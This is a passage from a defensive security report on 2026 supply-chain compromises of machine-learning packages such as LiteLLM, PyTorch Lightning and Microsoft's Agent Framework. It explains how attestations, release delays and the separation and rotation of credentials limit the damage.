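Attackers also gain different things from these attacks. The torchtriton package affected only users of nightly builds, and PyTorch heard of it within days. An attacker who controlled the pipeline could have reached many more people through PyTorch's official releases, although nobody tested how long a malicious release would have gone unnoticed. Jia Tan worked patiently towards something harder to get: root access to ordinary servers, through a trusted maintainer's release, with few signs of an attack. But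 a quick attack can still give lasting access, because a stolen SSH key works until somebody replaces it, even if the package that stole it was online for less than a week.

It makes sense for defenders to fix these two weaknesses before investigating maintainers, since an attacker who can get in within a week has no reason to spend two years becoming a maintainer. Checking who maintains the project would not have prevented either case, because PyTorch's maintainers were honest and well known. Its users needed a safer installer configuration, and PyTorch needed to separate its test machines from its release credentials. Both changes are easier than judging the intentions of thousands of strangers, and a team can test whether they work by trying to install a harmless package from the wrong index, or by checking which credentials a test job can see.

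## Deciding when to trust a new release: hijacked publishers, provenance and delay

Hash pinning keeps a training machine on releases that its team has already accepted, but the team eventually has to accept newer ones. In 2026 intruders published malicious releases of several genuine machine-learning packages, including PyTorch Lightning in April, LiteLLM in October and Microsoft's Agent Framework in November. The remedies for dependency confusion would not have helped, because the installer fetched the package the user had asked for from the correct index.

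### PyTorch Lightning

PyTorch Lightning organises training code, so it often runs on machines with access to training data and model weights. On 30 April somebody published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 with code that harvested credentials. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, the code also used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of any other packages the victim had permission to release.

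OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) reproduces the advisory that Lightning AI, the company behind the framework, issued the same day. The company told users to return to version 2.6.1, replace every credential that might have leaked and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. The advisory gives neither the discoverer nor the hour of removal. When the company last updated the advisory, on 12 May, it was still looking for the cause.

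The best evidence about the cause comes from upload records in Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*. Lightning's release job normally publishes lightning, pytorch-lightning and lightning-fabric within seconds of one another. This time only lightning received new versions, and the uploads came from a computer running Python 3.14 instead of the usual 3.9. Safety concludes that somebody probably used valid publishing credentials outside the normal pipeline. The records cannot show whether they came from a leaked token, a hijacked account or an infected computer.

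The advisory lists the affected package as pytorch-lightning, but Safety found malicious versions only under the name lightning, so anyone checking their machines should search for both names. They should also check more than one vulnerability database, since the entry in Python's own advisory database dates from 29 June, 60 days after the attack.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from more than 100 providers through one interface. Many teams run it as a shared server that stores all their provider keys, which makes it an attractive target. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, intruders had already hijacked LiteLLM once, in March, and the project had then rebuilt its release process with a separate repository for releases.

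*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file containing it and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an intruder used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token that the agents needed to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's rights.

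For the next eleven days the intruder could change any of LiteLLM's repositories. The intruder ran build jobs that copied out more credentials, including two engineers' tokens, and then tried to make the release repository package code from a different, malicious repository. Strict approval rules blocked that change, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this requirement that same week to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, and the intruder had enough stolen tokens to do both. Wang concedes that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway.

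LiteLLM's official pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. The release included a program that ran every time Python started and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and the model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). It also included a backdoor in another file that Python runs at startup (Singh, 2026, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The malware could also load further code from elsewhere, according to Microsoft's analysis (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*).

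The release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI's copy was unavailable by 13:23. The container images stayed available until 14:20 because the company first had to wake the people who had access to that registry. Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. A team that waited until the next morning to replace its keys would have been too late to prevent this. Wiz thought the testing fitted a known crime in which thieves run models at the victim's expense.

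### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft's Agent Framework, installed as agent-framework, is a toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) dates the first malicious version, 1.26.1, to 20:35 UTC on 17 November. Researchers at OX Security were still studying it when someone restored the clean version, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). The intruder then uploaded 1.26.2 at 21:08, with much the same code in differently named files. Withdrawing the first release had evidently not removed the intruder's publishing access. Both versions were gone by about 21:20, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, or by 21:30 at the latest, according to Read.

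The code mainly targeted build pipelines. It searched environment variables, credential files and up to 300 other running processes for secrets, including tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It also requested identity tokens for twelve Microsoft Azure cloud services, including the machine-learning service.

The damage may have been small. The package is downloaded about 190,000 times a month, or only about 200 times every 45 minutes on average. The intruder also sent the stolen data to a free web service that limits requests, and Read confirmed that it captured at most 50. Any one of those requests could still contain a working credential for an important system.

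By 22 November Microsoft had not explained how the intruder gained the right to publish. Read suspects a direct upload to PyPI. The project's repository had no release or tag for 1.26.1, and the upload lacked the source archive and matching core package that normally come with a new version. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that somebody had hijacked an administrator's GitHub account, but KBY Technologies found no independent confirmation.

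### Publishing without a stored password

Maintainers of a PyPI project traditionally publish with an API token, a kind of password that works until somebody revokes it. Anyone who copies the token can publish from any computer. According to Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h*, an intruder used a copied token in June 2026 to publish to pantheon-agents, another AI package, whose source repository stayed clean.

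Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with proof of where the upload comes from:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and which release job may publish the package.
2. When that job runs, the build service gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the job. The token expires within minutes.
3. The job presents this token to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry.
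4. If they match, PyPI returns a temporary upload token for that package alone.

With trusted publishing, there is no lasting password to steal. But if a project adopts it and leaves an old API token active, a thief can still use that token.

A provenance attestation uses the same identity to show where a package came from. The release job calculates the hash of the finished package and puts it into a statement that also names the source and the build job. A certificate authority checks the job's identity token and issues a certificate valid for only minutes, which the job uses to sign the statement. A public log records the signing. A user can later check that the package has the stated hash, that the signature is valid, and that the repository and job are the expected ones. The last check is easy to forget, but without it a user could accept a valid attestation that an intruder produced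 from a new repository.

The SLSA specification (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far a user can rely on such a statement. Its levels for builds are cumulative:

| Build level | What it requires | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Anything |
| 1 | A statement of how the package was built | Write a false statement |
| 2 | A hosted build service that generates and signs the statement | Interfere with the build service from inside a job |
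| 3 | Isolation between builds, with signing keys out of reach of the project's own build steps | Give an honest build service malicious source code or instructions |

Even SLSA level 3 only establishes how a package was built. A separate SLSA scale, whose top level requires two people to review each change, covers how a project controls its source code.

### What the signatures would have covered

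In March 2026, an intruder used a maintainer's stolen access to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, bypassing the project's pipeline. Those versions therefore had no attestation, although recent genuine ones did, and anyone could have checked this. The JavaScript installer pnpm has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. A rule like that would also have caught the Lightning and agent-framework releases if those projects had attested their earlier versions and the intruders did bypass their pipelines.

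This protection failed in May 2026 for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An intruder planted code in a build cache that the project's genuine release job later loaded. The code ran inside that job and published malicious packages under its identity, so they had valid attestations. SLSA's level 3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache, because an attestation is only as reliable as the isolation between builds. Preventing this kind of attack requires keeping outsiders' test jobs completely separate from release jobs, as PyTorch also needed to do.

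LiteLLM's October release would have passed as well, because the official job ran in the official repository, even though it fetched code from somewhere else. SLSA's format can record such downloads but doesn't require the list to be complete. To catch the problem, a user would have had to compare the package with LiteLLM's public source code, which would have shown that the startup files had been added. The project could have noticed earlier, because switching off the release repository's approval rules left a record in its audit log. An alert to several people whenever those rules change would have been easy to set up.

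In the XZ attack, Jia Tan could have signed a level 1 statement for the backdoored tarball, since that level relies on the publisher's word. A hosted service at level 2 or 3 that built the tarball from the repository would have left out the altered script, unless Jia Tan had publicly added it to the repository or the build instructions. Either way, a genuine signature would have covered the test files that contained the backdoor, because a real maintainer had committed them to the repository.

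Attestations are good at exposing an intruder who has stolen the right to publish but does not control the pipeline. They do much less against an intruder who controls the pipeline, and almost nothing against a dishonest maintainer. They are still worth demanding because theft of publishing rights is common and the check is automatic. However, PyTorch's own wheels do not yet have them.

A cruder check, for newly added `.pth` files, would have flagged two of the three releases. LiteLLM 1.107.0 and both versions of agent-framework added one of these files, which Python can run whenever it starts. A few packages have good reason to include one, such as setuptools, which comes with torch. But updates rarely add one, so a team can have a script block any update that does until somebody has read the file.

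### How a release delay works

A release delay requires no judgement about the package. The installer checks when each file was uploaded to the index, ignores any file younger than the limit, and chooses among the rest. Without a delay, a build job requesting the newest agent-framework at 21:00 UTC on 17 November would have received 1.26.1, which was 25 minutes old. With a one-day delay, it would have received 1.26.0, uploaded on 12 November. With a seven-day delay, it would have received an older version, because 1.26.0 was only five days old.

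If a malicious release stays available for a time W and a team waits for a time D before installing it, the team is still exposed for W minus D, or not at all if D is at least as long as W. The table applies this to the cases so far and to guardrails-ai, a package for checking the output of language models, which Vulners' *PT-2026-41973* records as quarantined within about two hours. Each window runs from publication to removal, except for Lightning and XZ, where it ends with the public warning.

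| Release | Exposure without a delay | 1-day delay | 7-day delay | 30-day delay | 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 45 to 55 minutes in all | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 1 hour 43 minutes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| guardrails-ai 0.10.1 | About 2 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| axios | About 3 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
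| TanStack | Hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | Less than a day | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| torchtriton | 5 days | 4 days left | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| XZ 5.6.0 | 34 days | 33 days left | 27 days left | 4 days left | Blocked |

A one-day delay would have blocked every 2026 release in the table, and a seven-day delay would also have blocked torchtriton. A 30-day delay would have blocked nothing more, because a team using it could have installed XZ 5.6.0 from 25 March, four days before Freund's public warning. XZ is therefore the only incident that supports extending the delay to 60 days.

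These figures probably overstate how well short delays work. The table can include only discovered attacks, and credential stealers that run every time Python starts are fairly easy to discover. A quiet backdoor that nobody has found yet would have a much longer window. Attackers can also adapt by writing code that does nothing until a fixed date.

In practice, the delay also cannot work on an index that lacks upload times, as PyTorch's own index did in April 2026. It covers only what the Python installer fetches, so container images need to be pinned by hash as well. LiteLLM's malicious container images carried the tags "latest" and "main-stable", and a team that downloaded LiteLLM's images by those names would have received the malware whatever its Python settings.

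Transitive dependencies make a strict setting more important. For example, several versions of semantic-router accepted any LiteLLM release from 1.61.3 upwards, so a fresh installation could have fetched the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Semantic-Router package* (2026). A delay in the installer's settings applies to every package it installs, including those the user did not request.

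How often a team installs new software matters about as much as the delay. If a team updates once a week at a random time, it has a 0.4% chance of installing a malicious release that is available for 45 minutes. A build job that fetches the newest versions every hour has a 75% chance of installing the same release, and would certainly have installed the malicious LiteLLM release, which was available for longer. This is one reason why short-lived releases affect build pipelines most. Installing from a fixed list of versions in every automated job, and changing the list only at planned times, removes most of this risk even without a delay.

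### Whether waiting only postpones discovery

One objection to a seven-day delay is that if every user waited, nobody would run a malicious release in its first week, and everybody would install it on the eighth day. The answer depends on whether anyone can detect a malicious release before users run it.

Detecting crude malware mostly doesn't depend on ordinary users installing it. Security companies download and scan new packages as they appear. OX Security was examining the first agent-framework release within 33 minutes, and Vulners credits researchers with finding the malicious guardrails-ai release. Scanners would have had the same chance if every ordinary user had been waiting. A project's own maintainers can also notice a release they did not make, whether or not anyone has installed it.

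Other attacks were discovered only because someone was using the release. A developer discovered that LiteLLM's March release was malicious after a bug in it crashed a computer, and Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running Debian's development version. If everyone had held back XZ 5.6.0 for 60 days, Freund would not have seen the slow logins in March, and the discovery might have come 60 days later. Security companies are also more likely to write about malware they caught than malware they missed, so scanners look more effective in published reports than they are.

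The objection is therefore weak for credential stealers and fairly strong for careful backdoors. In practice not everyone will wait, since some people want new features at once and somebody has to test development versions. But a company that waits is relying on those people to take the risk for it. It can also help them and other users by running new releases during the waiting period on a few isolated test machines that hold no real credentials. These tests would also give the company a reason to trust the release beyond the absence of complaints.

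### Urgent fixes

The more serious objection is that a delay holds back security fixes along with malware. When a project publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and see where the flaw was. Turning that comparison into a working attack used to take a skilled person days or longer, but AI models now do much of this work. A seven-day delay could therefore give attackers enough time to exploit a publicly known flaw before a team installs the fix.

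However, a delay doesn't slow the response to a hijacked release, because the remedy is to return to an earlier version. Lightning's users went back to 2.6.1, LiteLLM's to 1.106.2 and agent-framework's to 1.26.0. A team that delays its updates would probably still have been running those versions. A delay slows the response only when the fix is a new version that corrects an honest mistake.

Several tools now let urgent fixes skip the waiting period. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, delays routine updates but not security updates. Pnpm lets a team exempt either a whole package or one exact version from its minimumReleaseAge setting. Exempting an exact version is much safer, because if a team permanently exempts a package that often needs urgent fixes, the next hijacked release of that package will skip the waiting period too.

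Attackers can exploit the exemption by calling their release urgent. The accounts that pressed Debian to adopt XZ 5.6.1 cited errors that the backdoor had caused. An exemption should therefore require a named flaw that somebody other than the publisher has confirmed and that affects the team's systems. Many flaws do not affect them. For example, a team can delay the fix for a flaw that lets strangers crash a web server if its training jobs never start that server.

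### A rule for choosing

For routine updates, seven days is a sensible minimum. It blocks every case in the table except XZ, and few training runs need a feature released that week. The team should apply the delay on the one machine where it creates its list of hashes, check attestations there, and look at any update that has lost its attestation or gained a startup file. For software that runs as root or accepts network connections, 60 days is better. A stable Linux distribution usually provides an even longer delay, and its packagers apply security fixes to the older version, so waiting rarely means going without those fixes. Sixty days is a long delay for PyTorch itself, which may publish its next minor release within that time, so a team that cannot wait that long should use the time it has for testing.

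An urgent fix can skip the delay once someone has confirmed the flaw and read the changes between the two versions, which are usually short. The team should exempt only that version, install it first on the machines that attackers can reach, and install it on the rest a day or so later. If nobody can read the changes in time, switching off the vulnerable feature or blocking access to it may be safer than installing an hour-old release.

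Nightly builds don't fit either rule, because their users want code that is less than a day old. Users who only need a feature missing from the stable version can choose a nightly build that is at least a week old, record its hash and those of its dependencies, and stay on it. Developers who need last night's code should run it on a machine without cloud credentials, publishing tokens or a route to the training cluster, and assume that one of these builds will eventually contain malicious code.

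## Limiting what a malicious package can reach: three incidents at AI companies in 2026

Even a team that delays its updates will sometimes install a malicious package. The damage then depends on what data the package can read on that machine and where it can send that data. Between 24 March and 11 May 2026, three attacks on open-source packages reached OpenAI (twice), the French developer Mistral AI, and Mercor, which supplies training data to several large AI companies.

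### LiteLLM and Mercor

The March attack on LiteLLM, seven months before the one in October, started with Trivy, a security tool that scans for known flaws. Intruders had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's build pipeline ran their code because it used the tool without pinning its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to stores of container images. The compromised scanner could therefore read all of these credentials, although it needed none of them.

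On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, somebody uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that did not belong to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also added a `.pth` file. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the uploads to 27 March, but that must be wrong, because LiteLLM was already updating its advisory on 25 March.

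Accounts also differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's incident report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. At LiteLLM's usual rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, 40 minutes would account for only 60,000 to 80,000, so PyPI's figure fits better. PyPI also estimates that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations in that period were unpinned and took the newest version. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

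Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, Mercor confirmed on 2 April that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web lists the data as 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Lapsus$ published samples, but these are weak evidence for the full amount, and it was unclear how the gang had obtained them.

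One lawsuit put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. When Mercor (2026) announced the end of its investigation on 25 June, it said the incident had affected sensitive information belonging to "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

AI companies had more reason to worry about their training methods. A supplier like Mercor sees how each customer selects and labels its data, and The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the intruders might have obtained this information. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers work on their own platforms. But even a small leak could do harm, since a few pages of labelling instructions could be valuable to a competitor.

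Meta paused its work with Mercor and began an investigation, as a spokesman confirmed to Bindley (2026) of the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects, according to The Next Web. Anthropic declined to comment to Bindley. Mercor said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it in the previous few months.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing job

Axios, a JavaScript library for web requests, gets nearly 100 million downloads a week. In the second half of March, people posing as the founder and staff of a real company were in contact with its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. Solar Designer (2026) copied parts of Saayman's account to a security mailing list. The impostors had set up a Slack workspace with the company's branding, links to its LinkedIn posts, and what Saayman presumes were fake profiles of its team and of other open-source maintainers.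 They then held a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, where Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the impostors remote control of the computer and access to his npm account.

The intruders published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second malicious version about 40 minutes later. Both required a package called plain-crypto-js, which installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. Users began to report the attack around 01:00, and the intruders used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another axios contributor told users about the deletions and contacted npm, which removed both versions by 03:15.

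Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, a suspected North Korean group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as financially motivated. The group had also targeted other maintainers of popular JavaScript packages, several of whom told the security company Socket about similar approaches, according to a longer report in The Hacker News. One was Pelle Wessman, who helps maintain the testing tool mocha. During a fake podcast recording, Wessman refused to install an app that would supposedly fix a technical problem. The callers then asked him to run a command, and when he refused that too, they deleted the conversation.

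While the malicious version was available, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran it. The job was used to sign the company's macOS apps, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A developer signs an app with a private key and a certificate so that users' computers can recognise who made it. Apple then scans and approves the signed app, a step called notarisation. By default, macOS blocks new downloads that lack this approval. Anyone who stole OpenAI's key and certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT.

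OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate. The reasons include timing, presumably because the malicious code ran before the certificate entered the job. OpenAI still treated the certificate as stolen and replaced it. It also reviewed every notarisation made with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected.

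### TanStack, two laptops and Mistral's packages

On 11 May intruders published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. Strobes Security's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) notes that nobody had stolen an npm password and that the whole team used two-factor authentication. According to GitLab's advisory, code the intruders had planted in TanStack's build cache read the release job's temporary publishing token from memory. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group that The Next Web and others link to the LiteLLM theft. The same campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day. The malware was a worm that spread by itself, using one victim's credentials to infect packages that others would install.

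Malware from the TanStack npm supply chain attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some of the internal source code repositories those employees could reach. The intruders copied "limited credential material" from the repositories but, according to OpenAI, no other information or code. The repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. OpenAI replaced all the certificates, and Mac users had to update their apps for the second time in about a month.

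Mistral was a victim of the worm and became a source of further infection. Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device. The attack led to malicious versions of the packages that customers use to call Mistral's models from their own programs. The JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version, mistralai 2.4.6, ran malicious code on Linux whenever a program imported it. The JavaScript and Python versions were each available for roughly three hours.

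Mistral's Python project normally used trusted publishing, but the intruder's upload bypassed its release pipeline, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026). This suggests some older publishing credential still worked. A project can rule this out by revoking its old tokens and then trying to publish with them.

### How much of the damage is known

| Company | What it confirmed | What it ruled out or found no evidence of | What others reported |
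|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor (LiteLLM) | Sensitive data of some experts affected; very limited effect on customer information | Effects on employee data; fraudulent use of experts' data | Up to 4 TB stolen; customers' training methods possibly exposed |
| OpenAI (axios) | A signing job ran the malware | Access to user data; compromise of its systems or intellectual property; altered software | A North Korean group was responsible |
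| OpenAI (TanStack) | Two employee devices infected; credentials copied from repositories | Access to user data; compromise of production systems or intellectual property; misuse of the credentials | TeamPCP was responsible |
| Mistral (TanStack) | A developer's device affected; malicious packages published | Any effect on its infrastructure | More than 170 packages hit in the same campaign |

The evidence behind these denials varies in quality. OpenAI could check for misuse of its Mac certificate by looking at notarisations, which an intruder would have had trouble hiding because Apple takes part in every one. It had to rely on its own logs to establish that nobody read other code. It hired an outside forensics firm both times, which is some reassurance, but the public has only OpenAI's summaries.

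In April, OpenAI said it had no evidence that "our systems" were compromised. In May it had to narrow this to "our production systems", because the intruders had compromised two employees' computers. Production systems are usually those that serve customers, and OpenAI did not say whether it included the machines that train its models. It said separately that it found no compromise of its intellectual property, which would normally include model weights.

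In August the security company CloudSEK widened the list of possible victims, naming more than 2,500 organisations whose data the LiteLLM attack had exposed. Nvidia was among them, according to ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*, though CloudSEK stressed that being on the list did not prove a compromise. The security company SOCRadar found that most of the organisations had probably lost their data earlier, through Trivy, according to Arghire's update at SecurityWeek. None of these accounts describes anyone reaching model weights or a training cluster. But an exposed cloud key might give access to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and the lists do not show what each key gave access to.

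### What OpenAI said went wrong

OpenAI gave two causes for the axios incident. Its GitHub job used a floating tag to refer to an action, which is a ready-made component. The owner of an action can move a tag such as "v4" to different code at any time, whereas the hash of a specific version always refers to the same code. The job also had no minimumReleaseAge setting, so it accepted a version of axios that was at most three hours old.

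Fixing only the tag might not have been enough. An action can install other packages when it runs, so even an action pinned by hash may fetch the newest axios unless its author has pinned those packages too. A team that has pinned all its actions should still check its build logs for anything the jobs download.

After the axios incident, OpenAI began introducing release delays, provenance checks and stronger protection for its pipeline credentials. When the TanStack attack came 41 days later, the two infected computers did not yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. The release delay must have been the setting that would have blocked it, because TanStack's malicious packages had valid attestations and would have passed a provenance check.

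Settings on individual laptops are hard to enforce, so it is understandable that OpenAI took six weeks. If a company has 5,000 laptops and configures 99% of them, 50 are still unprotected, and a worm can get in through any one of them. It is safer to enforce the delay through an internal mirror that withholds new releases, and to block direct connections from the company's network to the public registries. A laptop with the wrong settings then cannot install packages, so its user will ask for help. Laptops used at home need the same restriction, which the company can apply, for example, by routing their traffic through its network.

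### Listing and separating the secrets

The first step is to list every secret that each build job and each type of laptop can read. CloudSEK's advice to LiteLLM's victims, quoted in CPO Magazine, works well as a checklist. It covers credentials that the affected process can read, those in its memory or on disk, those the build system gives to the job, and those the job can get from an instance metadata service. An instance metadata service is an internal address where a cloud machine can request credentials for itself, so a job with no stored passwords may still be able to open the company's storage.

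GitHub masks secret values in its build logs, but this does not protect them from malware that can read memory. According to ITPro, the malware copied the real values that way. On laptops, the list of what a malicious package can reach should include every repository the user can read, because people leave secrets in repositories. OpenAI's signing certificates, for example, were in repositories that two employees could reach from their own computers.

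The list should also note what each secret can change, because a token that can rewrite the pipeline needs more protection than any secret inside it. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. This was a sensible response to the theft, but in October an intruder used the organisation owner's token to switch off the release repository's approval rules.

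Signing keys should never be in a job that installs packages, and they shouldn't be in files either. Someone who copies a key can use it anywhere until the company revokes it. A company can instead keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that produces signatures without revealing the key. An intruder who gets into the signing job can then request signatures only while the access lasts, and the device can record each request.

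A short lifetime limits the damage from theft of other credentials, as in trusted publishing. The main counterexample is the TanStack attack, in which intruders took a temporary token from a running job and used it within minutes. Short-lived credentials therefore work best when the jobs that receive them do not run code from outside the project.

Most credential stealers also have to send the stolen data somewhere. A build job usually needs to contact only a few addresses, and a firewall can block the rest. A list of permitted addresses would have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending data to models.litellm.cloud, which a list of forbidden addresses would have missed because the domain was new and looked legitimate. The firewall also has to control DNS queries, which the fake torchtriton package used to send out its data. An intruder can still send data to a permitted service. If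 a job must be able to upload to GitHub, for example, malware in the job may be able to upload there too, so teams should allow only downloads wherever they can.

### Practising the replacement of credentials

Replacing credentials, known as rotation, often takes longer than people expect. OpenAI waited about four weeks after each announcement before fully revoking its old Mac certificate, because revoking it immediately could have stopped users from installing its apps or opening them for the first time. In the meantime, it had Apple refuse new notarisations, which removed most of the danger. A company that has planned its rotation will know which partners to call and what will break.

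The old credential has to be revoked separately when a new one is issued, and LiteLLM's October attack succeeded because somebody had skipped that step. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that in August the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some keys stolen in the March attack still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had rotated them. A rehearsal should therefore end with somebody checking that the old key no longer works.

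The order of the response also matters. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that Socket advised victims to replace npm tokens first, then GitHub tokens, Amazon credentials and those for internal systems. This makes sense against a worm, since publishing tokens let it spread to other people. But Strobes Security warned that the malware harmed victims who revoked a stolen token. A team should therefore disconnect the infected machine first, then revoke the stolen credentials and replace them from a clean machine. OpenAI lists its own steps in that order, starting with isolating the affected systems.

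### One build job, before and after

Suppose a company runs a nightly job that builds the container image for its training runs. The job fetches the company's code, installs the newest Python packages that meet the requirements, runs some tests, scans the image for known flaws, signs it and uploads it to an internal registry. The training cluster accepts any image with a valid signature. Every step of the job runs on one machine, as it did at LiteLLM, and any package the job installs can read four secrets.

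| Secret | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Source code token | Can change every repository; lasts until revoked | Can read one repository; expires when the job ends |
| Cloud storage key | Opens both test data and model checkpoints | Removed; the tests use public data |
| Image signing key | In a file on the build machine | In a hardware device that only the signing job can contact |
| Registry password | Works from anywhere; lasts until changed | Replaced by a token that only the publishing job receives, valid for ten minutes |

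A malicious package arrives one night, two hours after its release. In the original job, it runs during installation, copies all four secrets and sends them to the attacker. The attacker can then read the checkpoints, alter the company's code, and sign and upload images that the cluster will accept. The attacker keeps this access even if the company removes the package the next morning.

The company then splits the job into four, each on a fresh machine:

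1. The first job installs packages from a hash-pinned list, through an internal mirror that withholds releases less than seven days old. It runs the tests and places the finished image in a holding area. It cannot contact the internet.
2. The second job scans the image without starting it. The scanner is pinned too, and the job has no credentials for publishing.
3. The third job receives only the image's hash and the test and scan results. It installs nothing, runs nothing from the image, and asks the hardware device to sign the hash.
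4. The fourth job copies the image with that hash to the registry.

The delay would keep out the two-hour-old package. A malicious package that got past the delay would have access only to a token for reading one repository, which the job had already copied, and permission to put an image in the holding area. It would have no direct connection for sending anything out. A compromised scanner, like the one at LiteLLM, would not have access to anything that could publish a release.

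However, the malicious package would still be inside the image. It could make the tests appear to succeed, and the third job would then sign the image. Separating the jobs protects the company's credentials but doesn't make the image safe, and the image runs next to the model weights. The team still has to check what goes onto the list and limit what the image can reach once training starts.

The new arrangement is also more expensive to run, because four machines have to start instead of one and somebody has to update the list of permitted addresses when it blocks a legitimate tool. Tests that need a real model are harder to accommodate because they cannot use public data. The company could run them in a separate job with a key that opens only one old checkpoint. For a small team, removing the storage key and moving the signing step to its own machine would bring most of the benefit, and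 a competent engineer could probably do both within a week.

### What these thefts say about patient states

All three incidents look like ordinary crime. TeamPCP works with extortion gangs, and Lapsus$ tried to sell Mercor's data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) says that access through axios could be useful for espionage, but that UNC1069 is known mainly for stealing cryptocurrency. Nothing suggests that either group chose its package to reach OpenAI. Both infected a great many machines at once and outsiders noticed within hours, whereas an intelligence agency that wanted to stay inside an AI company for years would be very unlikely to release a worm.

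This is a good argument about motive, but the malicious code had the same access whatever its owner wanted. For a short time in March, outsiders' code ran in the job that signs OpenAI's Mac software, and in May it ran on computers whose users could read internal repositories. A state could have written the same code to activate only on OpenAI machines. Other users would then have had fewer symptoms to report, although companies that scan new packages might still have found it. Any serious intelligence service could also easily spend two weeks deceiving one maintainer. UNC1069, a group linked to a state, already does this, although it does so for money.

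The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how likely a patient state is to use this route, and better evidence of how far it would get on the first day. They don't show what would have happened next. An employee's laptop may be several barriers away from a training cluster, and no one is known to have tested those barriers in either OpenAI incident. Someone appears to be interested in the company for reasons other than quick theft. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, though the device has no known connection to the packages.

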